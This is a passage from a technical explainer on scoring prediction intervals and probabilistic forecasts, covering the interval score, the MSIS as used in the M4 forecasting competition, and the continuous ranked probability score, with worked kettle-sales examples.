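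The best bounds do not depend on the shape of the forecast distribution beyond them, just as they did not depend on its shape between them in the earlier two-humped example. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that a television chef recommends the kettle, and otherwise keeps the usual bell curve. The best upper bound is then 151, whether the forecaster expects the recommendation to bring 200 sales or 4,000. Because 2% is below the break-even chance of 2.5%, stretching the interval to reach those sales would worsen the expected score. If the chef does recommend the kettle, the penalty will be far larger at 4,000 sales than at 200, but the increase is the same for every forecaster whose upper bound was too low, so the difference between two such forecasters' scores depends only on their bounds. A shop that needs to plan for a rare surge in sales should ask for a higher quantile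 or the full distribution.

### Why the penalty takes this form

Other strictly consistent scores for a central interval exist. As with a single quantile, an evaluator can replace L, U and y by increasing functions of them before calculating the losses, and can weight the two losses unequally. Brehmer and Gneiting note that, under some regularity conditions, essentially all strictly consistent scores for central intervals have this form. They then ask what further requirements would single out one member of the family, and consider three:

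- Translation invariance means that adding the same number to L, U and y leaves the score unchanged.
- Positive homogeneity means that changing the units rescales the score in proportion. For example, counting kettles in dozens should divide it by twelve.
- Symmetry means that turning the number line around leaves the score unchanged, so a miss of ten kettles above the interval costs the same as a miss of ten below.

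They prove that requiring symmetry and translation invariance leaves only the interval score, up to a constant factor and an added term that depends only on the outcome. Requiring symmetry and positive homogeneity gives the same result if the score is also differentiable in the interval's two endpoints.

If the upper end U equals the outcome y, its loss is zero and the remaining penalty is proportional to g(y) − g(L), where g is the increasing function applied to the lower end L. Translation invariance requires this difference to stay the same when y and L shift by the same amount. So g rises equally over any two stretches of equal length, which makes it a straight line. By the same argument, the function applied to the upper end is also a straight line, and symmetry requires the two lines to have equal weight.

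These requirements are less natural for a quantity that grows over time, because a 10% error may matter equally at every size. Taking logarithms before scoring gives the intervals from 50 to 100 and from 100 to 200 equal width. This score is still strictly consistent for positive outcomes, and the theorem does not rule it out because it is not translation invariant.

The evaluator can also target a different pair of quantiles by setting different penalties for misses below and above the interval. In the general version described by Askanazi and colleagues, each unit of miss adds λ_L to the score below the interval and λ_U above it, and the best ends are the quantiles at levels 1/λ_L and 1 − 1/λ_U. With penalties of 100 and 25, these are the 0.01 and 0.96 quantiles, the ends of the off-centre 95% interval mentioned earlier. The method works for any pair of quantiles that the evaluator specifies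 in advance.

### Shortest intervals on skewed data

Many forecasters prefer to report the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) describes this choice as particularly well-motivated because it applies the aim of sharpness subject to calibration directly to intervals. The shortest and central intervals are the same for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but they differ for a skewed one, where the central interval has the better expected interval score.

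Suppose the shop launches a new kettle, and its first-month sales follow an exponential distribution with mean 100. Low sales are the most likely, and the density falls steadily from zero. The shortest 95% interval therefore starts at zero and runs to 300. The central interval runs from 2.5 to 369. Three forecasters submit the following:

| Forecaster | Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected score |
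|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution, central interval | 2.5 to 369 | 95.0% | 366 | 468 |
| Correct distribution, shortest interval | 0 to 300 | 95.0% | 300 | 500 |
| Wrong mean of 85, central interval | 2.2 to 314 | 93.5% | 311 | 486 |

The forecaster with the shortest interval knows the distribution perfectly but gets the worst score. By the break-even rule, that interval is too short: sales exceed 300 with a probability of 5%, so each further kettle of width would add 1 point to the score and remove 2 points of penalty on average. The forecaster with the wrong mean gets a better score, even though that interval is longer and its coverage is too low. Askanazi and colleagues give a similar example with 75% intervals, where a correct shortest interval scores 0.29 and a longer interval with only 70% coverage scores 0.26.

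They regard this as a failure because, when intervals are labelled only with a target percentage, they require the correct shortest interval to have the lowest expected score. They also want the score to trade width against coverage sensibly, to avoid the Casella paradox, and to be computable without knowing the true distribution or the quantiles the forecasters used.

A flat penalty per miss shows how these criteria conflict. For the shop's usual bell curve, with standard deviation 20, a flat penalty of 342 points makes the correct 95% interval optimal. The same penalty makes a 97.8% interval optimal in a quiet month, when the standard deviation is 10, and an 88.3% interval optimal in a busy month, when it is 40. The evaluator would have to know the distribution to set the penalty correctly. Askanazi and colleagues examined several other approaches and found that none met all the criteria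 in general.

Brehmer and Gneiting showed that the search could not succeed in many practical settings. They illustrate this with an example from Frongillo and Kash. Under distribution A, 95% of the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 100 kettles and the other 5% evenly between 200 and 500, so the shortest 95% interval runs from 0 to 100. Under distribution B, 95% is spread evenly between 0 and 200 and the other 5% is again between 200 and 500, so the shortest 95% interval runs from 0 to 200.

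A mixture of the two with a tiny weight on B has slightly less than 95% of its probability between 0 and 100. Because A has no probability between 100 and 200, the shortest interval jumps to 0 to 200. But the expected score of any fixed interval changes only gradually with the weight. If the expected score is better for 0 to 100 than for 0 to 200 under A, it must still be better when the weight on B is small enough, even though 0 to 100 is no longer the correct interval. So no score is strictly consistent for the shortest interval if the possible distributions include these mixtures.

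They extend this result to many other distributions with gaps, and prove a separate version for count data that covers all single-peaked distributions with a given peak above zero. The count version is more relevant to retail sales. The gap condition excludes distributions whose density is positive everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions. They left open whether a strictly consistent score exists for those distributions.

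Forecasters with skewed data need to know which interval the evaluator will score. If the evaluator uses the interval score, they should submit the two quantiles that bound the central interval, even though software for Bayesian models often reports a shortest interval. Converting from one to the other requires the forecast distribution, so an evaluator who has collected only shortest intervals can't correct the comparison afterwards. Central intervals also remain central when the scale changes. If a forecaster models the logarithm of sales, exponentiating the two ends gives the correct central interval for sales, but a shortest interval for the logarithm generally does not become a shortest interval for sales.

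Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to abandon intervals and publish full densities, which proper scores can compare. Brehmer and Gneiting also regard full distributions as the gold standard, but recommend central intervals and the interval score for competitions that require intervals. Askanazi and colleagues accept that quantile-based scores are reasonable when the quantiles are known, which narrows their disagreement with Brehmer and Gneiting.

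An evaluator who values short intervals can fix the width instead of the coverage. The shop could ask for the 40-kettle range most likely to contain next month's sales, and award one point if sales fall within it. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this score is strictly consistent for such a range, and essentially the only one that is. However, the width then doesn't reflect the forecaster's uncertainty, because the shop chose it.

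## The mean scaled interval score in the M4 competition

Since the early 1980s, Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions in which all entrants forecast the same set of time series. The fourth, M4, ran from January to May 2018 and made the MSIS widely known. Entrants received 100,000 series from areas such as finance, industry and demographics, without their names or dates. For each series, they submitted point forecasts for a fixed number of future steps and could add a 95% prediction interval for every step.

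Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, describe the size of the task:

| Frequency | Series | Steps to forecast | Seasonal lag m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 12 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 1 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 1 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 24 |

A complete set of intervals had almost 1.28 million pairs of bounds. The seasonal lag m is the number of steps per season used in scoring. The organisers set it to 1 for weekly and daily data, treating those series as non-seasonal.

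### What the organisers measured

The organisers ranked intervals by the MSIS and also reported the absolute coverage difference (ACD), according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. They ranked point forecasts separately, by a weighted average of a percentage error (sMAPE) and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). The MASE divides the absolute error by the same denominator as the MSIS.

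The ACD is the absolute difference between a method's coverage and the target of 0.95, so methods that cover 92% and 98% of outcomes both have an ACD of 0.03. The ACD had no effect on the ranking, which makes sense because it is easy to achieve the target coverage with useless intervals.

The ACD can also miss errors that cancel when coverage is averaged over the forecast horizon. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020), in *Card forecasts for M4*, found that standard intervals for yearly data were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead. They therefore aimed for good coverage at each horizon, using a formula in which uncertainty grows faster with the horizon. If each value depends on the previous one with a coefficient of 0.9, the standard formula makes the six-year-ahead interval 1.9 times as wide as the one-year-ahead interval, while theirs makes it 4.7 times as wide.

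### The formula

Suppose a series has T training observations y₁ to y_T, and the forecaster issues intervals from L_t to U_t for the next H steps. The denominator is the seasonal naive error,

d = (1/(T − m)) · Σ |y_t − y_{t−m}|, summed over t = m + 1 to T,

which is the average absolute change from one season to the same season in the next cycle. The score for the series is

MSIS = (1/d) · (1/H) · Σ [(U_t − L_t) + (2/α)·max(L_t − y_t, 0) + (2/α)·max(y_t − U_t, 0)],

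summed over t = T + 1 to T + H. M4 used α = 0.05, so the penalty factor is 40. The organisers' overall figure is the average over all series.

Take two years of the shop's quarterly kettle sales: 280, 300, 310 and 410 in the first year, then 300, 290, 340 and 430 in the second. With m = 4, the changes from one year to the next are 20, 10, 30 and 20 in absolute value, so d is 20 kettles. The forecaster then issues intervals for the third year:

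| Quarter | 95% interval | Outcome | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 to 360 | 320 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 250 to 350 | 354 | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| 3 | 290 to 400 | 345 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 4 | 380 to 510 | 470 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

The average interval score is 150 kettles, and dividing by 20 gives an MSIS of 7.5. If the second interval had extended just far enough to include 354, the MSIS would have been about 5.6.

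Dividing by d removes the units. If the shop counts its kettles in dozens, the interval scores and d are both divided by twelve, and the MSIS stays at 7.5. The organisers could therefore average over series measured in kettles, dollars and people without those with the largest numbers dominating the result.

The choice of m can change the MSIS greatly. With m = 1, the denominator for the kettle series would be the average change from one quarter to the next, which is 56 kettles because of the jump before Christmas each year, and the same intervals would have an MSIS of 2.7. Castle and colleagues, who entered the competition, learned the values of m only after it had ended.

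The denominator depends only on the training data, so it is fixed before anyone makes a forecast. The two correct quantiles therefore still have the lowest expected score for each series, and a forecaster should still report them. However, the denominator affects how much each series counts in the overall average. Halving it doubles the contribution of a series, which can change the ranking when one method does better on some series and another does better on others.

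### Where the denominator fails

If every value in a series equals the value one seasonal cycle earlier, d is zero and the score is undefined. Castle and colleagues had the same problem with the MASE, which they set to zero for such series. This gives every forecaster a perfect score on those series, however bad the forecast.

Nearly constant series are more troublesome, because the score is defined but can be enormous. Suppose yearly sales of a kettle have changed only once in 20 years, by one unit. The denominator is then 0.05. An interval two units wide scores 40 even if it contains the outcome, and each unit by which the outcome falls outside it adds 800 at that step. In an average over a few hundred series, one such miss could outweigh all the other scores.

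Steady growth causes a different problem, because past changes are smaller than future ones. Suppose the shop's yearly sales start at 100 kettles and grow by 10% a year for 15 years. The average past change is 21 kettles, but the next one will be 42. After 30 years of this growth, the next change is more than three times the past average.

Castle and colleagues analyse this in the MASE. They consider a naive forecast, which repeats the last observation, and estimate its expected MASE one step ahead for three kinds of series. If the series fluctuates around a fixed mean, or if its changes have a stable distribution, the expected value is about 1. If its growth rates have a stable distribution, the expected value is approximately

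g^T ÷ (average of 1, g, g², …, g^(T−1)),

where g is the expected growth factor per step. This is above 1 whenever g is, and increases with the length of the history. In a simulation with 15 observations, average growth of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the MASE averaged 1.4. Naive forecasts had similar values on M4's yearly data, which led Castle and colleagues to conclude that growth rates describe a typical yearly series better than absolute changes do.

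Another of their simulations shows how large the effect can be. They generated yearly series from one process and forecast them six years ahead with the same method. With 28 years of history, the sMAPE was 13.87 and the MASE 3.22. With 250 years of history, of which the method used only the last 40, the sMAPE was almost unchanged at 14.00, but the MASE rose to 16.62 because the early years, when the series were small, had shrunk its denominator. M4's yearly series range from 13 to 835 observations, so their denominators cover very different periods of growth.

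The MSIS has the same denominator and therefore the same problem. Dividing by d gives extra weight to series with a long record of growth, which is unrelated to the quality of the forecasts or the importance of the series. It does not change the order of forecasters on any one series, since they all share d.

### The dispute over a single interval

The original plan for M4 had no contest for intervals. In *M4 Forecasting Competition* (November 2017), Hyndman noted that the organisers encouraged entrants to submit intervals but had not specified their coverage, and apparently did not intend to use them in choosing the winners. He wanted full forecast distributions instead, such as all percentiles from 1% to 99%, scored with the CRPS. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition had already done this. Failing that, he suggested several coverage levels, such as 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%.

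In *M4 Forecasting Competition*, Makridakis replied that the point was valid but that asking for full distributions would have excluded more than 95% of methods. These included machine learning methods and those based on exponential smoothing, which forecasts from averages that give recent observations the most weight. He thought such methods could not even produce intervals. He chose to encourage intervals and offer a prize for the most accurate ones.

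Hyndman disagreed about which methods could produce prediction intervals. Exponential smoothing has a standard underlying statistical model that provides them, and he had described a way to get them from neural networks too. The organisers later published guidelines that specified 95% intervals and a scaled version of the interval score. In *M4 Forecasting Competition update*, Hyndman welcomed the score because it penalises both wide intervals and observations that fall outside them, and he thought the competition was much improved.

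Judging by the entries, Makridakis seems to have been too pessimistic about intervals. The organisers' code repository, Mcompetitions' *M4-methods*, holds 49 valid sets of point forecasts and 20 valid sets of intervals, so about two in five entrants supplied intervals even though they were optional. It is harder to tell how many could have supplied good full distributions. A method that calculates a standard error and assumes a bell curve can produce any percentile. But Doornik and colleagues had tuned the width of their intervals on held-back data for one level only, and named the lack of other levels as a shortcoming. They would have had to repeat that work for the rest of the distribution. Entries would also have been very large, since 99 percentiles for every step would have meant about 126 million numbers per entry.

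Each M4 entry provides only a point forecast and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate the CRPS, which requires the whole distribution function, or an average of quantile losses over many levels, which requires the quantiles at those levels. An evaluator also cannot judge whether a method's 50% or 80% intervals were good.

One could treat the point forecast as the median and score three quantiles. This would be fair to Doornik and colleagues, who forecast the logarithm of each series and converted back without a correction, which gives the median. It might be unfair to others, because the competition judged point forecasts partly by the sMAPE, and Castle and colleagues point out that this measure favours forecasts that are too high. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 120 has an sMAPE of 18%, while a forecast of 80 has an sMAPE of 22%. An entrant who took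 advantage of this would have reported a forecast above the median.

An evaluator could also fit a bell curve to the two bounds and calculate its CRPS. But the score would depend on the evaluator's choice of curve, and many entrants never claimed that their forecasts had that shape.

### How the leading methods did

Slawek Smyl of Uber won both contests, with the most accurate point forecasts and the most precise intervals, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice*. Smyl (2020) describes the method in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*. It combines a standard exponential smoothing model with a neural network. Each series has its own smoothing parameters, but all the series share the network's weights. Castle and colleagues found that the method's point forecasts for simulated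 yearly data were no better than naive ones when they applied it to each series separately, so its advantage seems to come from what it learns across series.

The point forecast and interval rankings also agree on fifth and sixth place. Fiorucci and Louzada (2020), in *GROEC*, combined three statistical methods, giving more weight to those with better past accuracy, and placed fifth in both. The entry described in *A simple combination of univariate models* used the median of four models' point forecasts and the median of their interval bounds, and placed sixth in both. But the point forecast ranking had 49 entries and the interval ranking had 20, so fifth place is a stronger result in the former. The interval ranking also excludes methods that were entered without intervals, even if they would have produced excellent ones.

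Doornik and colleagues submitted the third-placed intervals. Their method, Card, averages two simple forecasts and then refines the average with a richer model. Their intervals are a useful test of the score because the competition asked for 95% intervals and they submitted 90% intervals. They chose 90% because it gave a marginally lower MSIS on the yearly data they held back for testing, but they discovered after the deadline that this was not true at the other frequencies.

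In theory, 95% intervals should score best under M4's penalty factor. For a normal distribution, submitting the correct 90% interval instead raises the expected score by 6%, from 4.68 to 4.96 standard deviations, because the expected penalty more than doubles. But this assumes that the true quantiles are known. If a method's estimated 95% intervals are too wide for some group of series, its 90% intervals may be closer to the correct 95% intervals.

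Castle and colleagues report an ACD of 0.007 for these intervals, measured against their own target of 90%. Coverage was therefore within a percentage point of 90%, and about five points short of the competition's target. The intervals still ranked third by MSIS, ahead of 17 other entries. This is possible because an observation just outside an interval adds little to the score.

The same results show how errors can cancel in the ACD. Card's average ACD across frequencies, weighted by the number of series, is about 0.010, higher than the 0.007 for all series together, so coverage must have been too high at some frequencies and too low at others.

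### Why scores differ between frequencies

Card's MSIS was 30.20 on the yearly series and 6.14 on the hourly ones. The formula itself produces large differences between frequencies, so this gap does not mean that Card's hourly intervals were five times as good as its yearly ones.

A random walk makes this clear. Suppose a series changes at every step by an independent normal amount with mean zero, and a forecaster knows its true quantiles. One step ahead, the expected interval score is 4.68 standard deviations of a step. The average absolute change is 0.80 standard deviations, so the expected MSIS with m = 1 is about 5.86, provided that the training history is long. Forecast uncertainty h steps ahead grows with √h, while the denominator grows with √m. For a whole horizon, the expected MSIS is therefore

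5.86 × (average of √1, √2, …, √H) ÷ √m.

The table compares these values with the scores that Castle and colleagues report for Card, first as submitted and then with the improved intervals they developed later:

| Frequency | Perfect forecaster, random walk | Card as submitted | Card with new intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10.6 | 30.20 | 26.50 |
| Quarterly | 6.0 | 9.85 | 8.82 |
| Monthly | 5.0 | 9.49 | 8.12 |
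| Weekly | 14.8 | 16.47 | 15.78 |
| Daily | 15.3 | 29.13 | 26.60 |
| Hourly | 5.6 | 6.14 | 5.85 |
| All series | 7.0 | 15.18 | 13.31 |

Even a perfect forecaster would have about three times as high an MSIS on daily data as on monthly data. The daily forecasts extend 14 steps ahead, but the denominator reflects the change over a single day. The monthly forecasts extend 18 steps ahead, and the denominator reflects the change over a full year. (The random walk is only a rough guide to real series. Hourly data, for instance, have strong daily patterns.)

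Card's yearly score is nearly three times the random walk value. One likely reason is that the series grow, which makes the denominator smaller relative to future changes. Another is that large shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies. Castle and colleagues found much fatter tails in their model's errors when they fitted it to the yearly data.

These differences affect the overall score. Yearly series make up 23% of the M4 series but account for 46% of Card's total MSIS, while monthly series make up 48% and account for 30%. An entrant who wanted to win the interval prize would have benefited from concentrating on yearly data, even though the great majority of individual forecasts were at other frequencies.

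### Improving the intervals afterwards

For the new intervals, Castle and colleagues modified the standard formula for how forecast errors accumulate. They allowed for uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters, used a distribution with fatter tails than the normal when the history is short, and added some extra width. The extra width increases with the horizon at most frequencies and shrinks as the history gets longer. For a yearly series with 28 observations, it is about 0.05 on the logarithmic scale six years ahead, or roughly 5% of the forecast, before multiplication by the factor that sets the coverage. They chose these amounts by holding back part of the training data and aiming for reasonable coverage at every horizon and a low MSIS. The method can produce intervals at any level, so they could now issue the 95% intervals the competition had asked for.

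The overall MSIS fell 12%, from 15.18 to 13.31. Moving from 90% to 95% intervals would account for about half of that drop if the errors were normal, and the rest presumably came from better widths. The ACD barely reflected the improvement, at 0.007 against the old target and 0.008 against the new one.

The point forecasts were practically the same in both versions, with a combined point score of 0.865 before and 0.864 after. A method's intervals can thus improve substantially without changing its point ranking. Castle and colleagues then improved the point forecasts by adding a third simple method to the average for yearly, quarterly and monthly data. This lowered the point score to 0.849 but the MSIS only to 13.10. For this method, correcting the width of the intervals improved the MSIS far more than slightly improving their centre.

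Castle and colleagues say that these scores would have been among the best in the competition, but the new intervals were produced after the deadline, when the outcomes were already public.

### Fitting a model to the MSIS

Forecasters usually fit a model by choosing the parameters under which the past data are most probable. This should also produce good intervals if the model is correct, but if it is wrong, the parameters that best describe the data as a whole may give poor 95% bounds.

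In *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2020) used the MSIS directly to fit exponential smoothing models. Their method starts with a range of plausible parameter values and gives more weight to those whose past forecasts scored well. It replaces the probability of the data in the usual Bayesian calculation with the exponential of the negative cumulative score, so a lower MSIS means a higher weight.

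They tested the method on M4's 23,000 yearly series. It almost always had a lower MSIS than exponential smoothing fitted in the usual way. In many cases it also beat all four of the competition's top-ranked methods, although its model was much simpler than the winner's. Some of the difference in MSIS between entries may therefore reflect how closely each entrant tuned its model to that score. A forecaster who needs good 50% intervals can't assume that a model tuned to the 2.5% tails will provide them.

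### Mean and median MSIS

M4 averaged the MSIS over series with the ordinary mean, so a few very bad forecasts could badly worsen an entry's score. Doornik and colleagues designed Card with this in mind. In many short yearly series, a simple model estimates that each value is the previous one multiplied by a number greater than one, so its forecasts grow exponentially. They noted that a single such forecast could distort the average, and restricted the model to prevent this growth.

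Some later studies report the median MSIS as well as the mean. O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *Generative Regression with IQ-BART*, tested a model that adds up many decision trees and takes the quantile level as one of its inputs, so it can produce any quantile. They applied it to daily series from M4, forecasting one step ahead and dividing each interval score by the average change from one day to the next. On 100 of these series, one method did well on the median MSIS but not on the mean.

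A few bad misses can make a method rank better by median MSIS than by mean MSIS. Suppose a method has an MSIS of 4 on 95 series and 200 on the other five. Its median is 4 and its mean is 13.8. A more cautious method that scores 6 on every series has a worse median but a much better mean.

The median rewards intervals that are too narrow, although it has the advantage of ignoring extreme outcomes and nearly constant series with tiny denominators. Suppose that each series contributes one interval and behaves like the shop's monthly sales, with independent normal outcomes and a standard deviation of 20 kettles. The denominator is then about 22.6 kettles. A correct 95% interval is 78.4 kettles wide and usually contains the outcome, so its median MSIS is 78.4/22.6, or about 3.5. A forecaster who reports the 60% interval as a 95% interval gets a median of 1.5, because that interval is only 33.7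 kettles wide and still contains the outcome more than half the time. The mean MSIS is 4.1 for the correct interval and 9.4 for the narrow one.

The interval score is useful because it penalizes misses, but misses have no effect on the median score if they occur in fewer than half the series. A method with a good median and a poor mean may have been unlucky on a few unusual series, or its intervals may be too narrow. Checking its coverage and the series with the highest scores would help to tell which.

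## The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Matheson and Winkler introduced it in 1976, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular score in meteorology for numerical quantities. It has three standard formulas, which always give the same number.

### A squared gap between distribution functions

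The usual definition is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where the integral runs over all values x. The term 1{x ≥ y} is a step function, equal to 0 below the outcome y and 1 from y upward. It is the distribution function that a forecaster with perfect foresight would have issued.

Suppose the kettle forecaster gives 80 sales a probability of 25%, 100 sales 50% and 120 sales 25%, and the shop then sells 110. The two functions differ only between 80 and 120:

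| Range of x | F(x) | Step function | Squared gap | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 20 | 1.250 |
| 100 to 110 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 | 10 | 5.625 |
| 110 to 120 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 10 | 0.625 |

The CRPS is the total, 7.5 kettles.

At each threshold x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that sales will be x or less, and the squared gap is the Brier score of that probability. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score added up over all thresholds. This also shows why it is strictly proper. If the true distribution is G, the expected Brier score at x is G(x)(1 − G(x)) + (F(x) − G(x))², so

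expected CRPS = ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx + ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

The first integral is the lowest achievable score, and the forecaster can't influence it. The second is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it is zero only if F and G are the same distribution. This penalty stays the same if F and G are swapped, so forecasting a standard deviation of 16 when the true value is 20 is penalized as much as forecasting 20 when the true value is 16.

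### A difference of average distances

The second formula is

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. In the example, the average distance from a draw to the outcome is 0.25 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 15. The average distance between two draws also happens to be 15, so the score is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5.

This matches the first formula because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate them. Below the outcome, a threshold x separates X from y with probability F(x). It separates X from X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)), and half of that is F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting this half from F(x) leaves F(x)², the squared gap. Above the outcome, the same subtraction gives (1 − F(x))².

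The second term gives forecasters an incentive to report their actual uncertainty. With the first term alone, they would get the best expected score by putting all the probability on the median.

If the forecast is a single number q, both draws equal q, so the second term disappears and the CRPS is the absolute error, |q − y|. Gneiting and Raftery value this because it allows direct comparison of point and probabilistic forecasts. The score is in the same units as the data. For the shop's usual bell curve, the point forecast of 100 scores 16.0 kettles on average, and the full distribution scores 11.3 on average.

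Replacing the absolute difference with certain other measures of distance gives a large family called kernel scores. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, these are the only proper scores for which the penalty for an error stays the same when forecast and truth are swapped. For forecasts of a single number, the CRPS is the only kernel score, up to a constant factor, that stays the same when a constant is added to all values and changes in proportion to the units.

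### Quantile loss over all levels

The third formula uses the forecast's quantiles q_τ:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ ρ_τ(q_τ, y) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

Bracher and colleagues give it without the 2, because their quantile loss already contains that factor.

In the three-point forecast, the quantile is 80 for levels up to 0.25, then 100 up to 0.75 and 120 above that. With sales of 110, the loss is 30τ in the lowest range, 10τ in the middle one and 10(1 − τ) in the highest. Integrating over τ gives 0.9375 + 2.5 + 0.3125 = 3.75, and doubling this gives 7.5 again.

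The link to the first formula comes from splitting each quantile loss into thresholds. If q_τ is below the outcome, every threshold between them adds τ per unit of length. If q_τ is above the outcome, every threshold between them adds 1 − τ. Now fix a threshold x below the outcome and ask which levels contribute there. They are the levels whose quantile is at or below x, which are those up to F(x). Together they add

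∫ from 0 to F(x) of τ dτ = ½·F(x)².

At a threshold x above the outcome, the quantile levels from F(x) to 1 contribute ½·(1 − F(x))² to the integral of the quantile loss over all levels. At a threshold below the outcome, the levels from 0 to F(x) contribute ½·F(x)². Each contribution is half the squared gap between F(x) and the outcome's step function, which is 0 below the outcome and 1 above it, so doubling the integral gives the CRPS.

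This formula can be interpreted as an average cost. Suppose many shops sell the same kettle, and each shop's cost per kettle short and cost per kettle left over add up to £2. The split between the two costs varies evenly from shop to shop. If every shop orders the quantile of the demand forecast that suits its costs, the CRPS is the average cost per shop in pounds.

### The score of a normal forecast

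Gneiting and Raftery write that a lack of explicit formulas held back the use of the CRPS. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ there is one:

CRPS = σ·[z·(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. The table applies the formula to the shop and adds the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome:

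| Sales | Absolute error of the median | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 110 | 10 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 120 | 20 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 140 | 40 | 29.1 | 5.9 |
| 160 | 60 | 48.7 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 88.7 | 16.4 |

The CRPS is above zero even when sales match the forecast median exactly, because the forecaster was unsure. When sales are far from the median, the CRPS equals the absolute error minus a constant σ/√π, here 11.3 kettles, so each further kettle of error adds one point. By contrast, the logarithmic score of a normal forecast grows with the square of the error.

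The value σ/√π is also the expected score of a correct normal forecast. A mean that is ten kettles off raises the shop's expected CRPS by 1.40, or 12%. Errors in the spread increase it much less. A standard deviation that is 20% too small raises it by 0.13 and one that is 20% too large raises it by 0.10, or about 1% in each case. The same two errors raised the expected score of the 95% interval by 10% and 6% respectively.

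### How little the tails count

A correct normal forecast has an expected quantile loss of σ·φ(z), where z is the standard normal quantile at level τ. Doubling this loss and integrating over the levels gives the expected CRPS, 2σ·∫ φ(z)² dz. Because φ(z)² is proportional to a normal density with variance ½, the share of the expected CRPS that comes from quantiles beyond ±z is 2(1 − Φ(√2·z)).

| Levels outside | Share of all levels | Share of expected CRPS |
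|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% | 34% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.025 to 0.975 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.005 to 0.995 | 1% | 0.03% |

Rankings depend on the extra loss that errors cause. If every quantile is off by the same small amount, the same shares apply to this extra loss. If the centre is right but the spread is slightly wrong, the errors increase towards the tails, and levels outside 0.025 to 0.975 account for about 5% of the extra loss, in line with their number.

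The continuous ranked probability score is least sensitive to errors in the probability of rare, very large events. Suppose that in one month out of 1,000 a bulk buyer takes the shop's sales to exactly 1,000 kettles. A forecaster who ignores the bulk buyer has a distribution function that is wrong by 0.001 over a stretch of almost 900 kettles. Squaring this error gives an extra expected score of only about 0.001² × 890 = 0.0009 kettles, on a total of about 12. Even in the month when the bulk buyer turns up, this forecaster scores 889, compared with 887 for one who gave the event its correct probability.

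In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network by minimising the CRPS to forecast wind speed at 124 British weather stations, and repeated the training 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 networks had almost the same CRPS and were all well calibrated overall. In strong winds, though, some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly calibrated, so choosing a network for these conditions by its CRPS would have been close to choosing at random.

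*Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the expected CRPS when both the outcomes and the forecasts have heavy tails. In one of the paper's cases, the correct forecast scores 0.58. A forecast that puts the chance of a one-in-100 event at one in 10,000 scores 0.68 under the formula, and so does a forecast that puts it at about one in 17. This tie is a weaker objection to the CRPS than it looks, because both forecasts are also wrong about ordinary outcomes, and any score that produces a single number will tie some overestimates with some underestimates.

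Taillardat and colleagues also prove that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected CRPS arbitrarily close to the best possible. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2019 result by Brehmer and Strokorb that extends this finding to proper scores in general, under weak conditions.

### Is leniency towards far misses a fault?

Bracher and colleagues constructed an example in which the CRPS and the logarithmic score disagree. Two forecasters predict a count, such as the number of hospital beds a city will need. Both use a negative binomial, a skewed distribution for counts. One forecast has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and the other has mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The outcome is 190, far above both means.

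| Forecast | Probability of exactly 190 | Logarithmic score | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, wider | 1 in 11,700 | 9.37 | 103.9 |
| Mean 80, narrower | 1 in 16,200 | 9.69 | 87.8 |

The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS from 23 quantiles. The exact CRPS is roughly 113 for the wider forecast and 95 for the narrower one, so both scores rank the forecasts in the same order. The wider forecast has the better logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the narrower one has the better CRPS because most of its probability was closer to 190.

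Bracher and colleagues think the narrower forecast was arguably more useful for planning beds. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under that forecast and 118 under the other. They also have a practical reason to prefer the CRPS when outcomes are hard to predict, as COVID-19 deaths were. The logarithmic score is infinite if a forecaster gave the outcome a probability of zero, so one such forecast makes their average score infinite. The organisers of a US influenza forecasting challenge prevented this by capping the penalty at 10, but the capped score is no longer proper.

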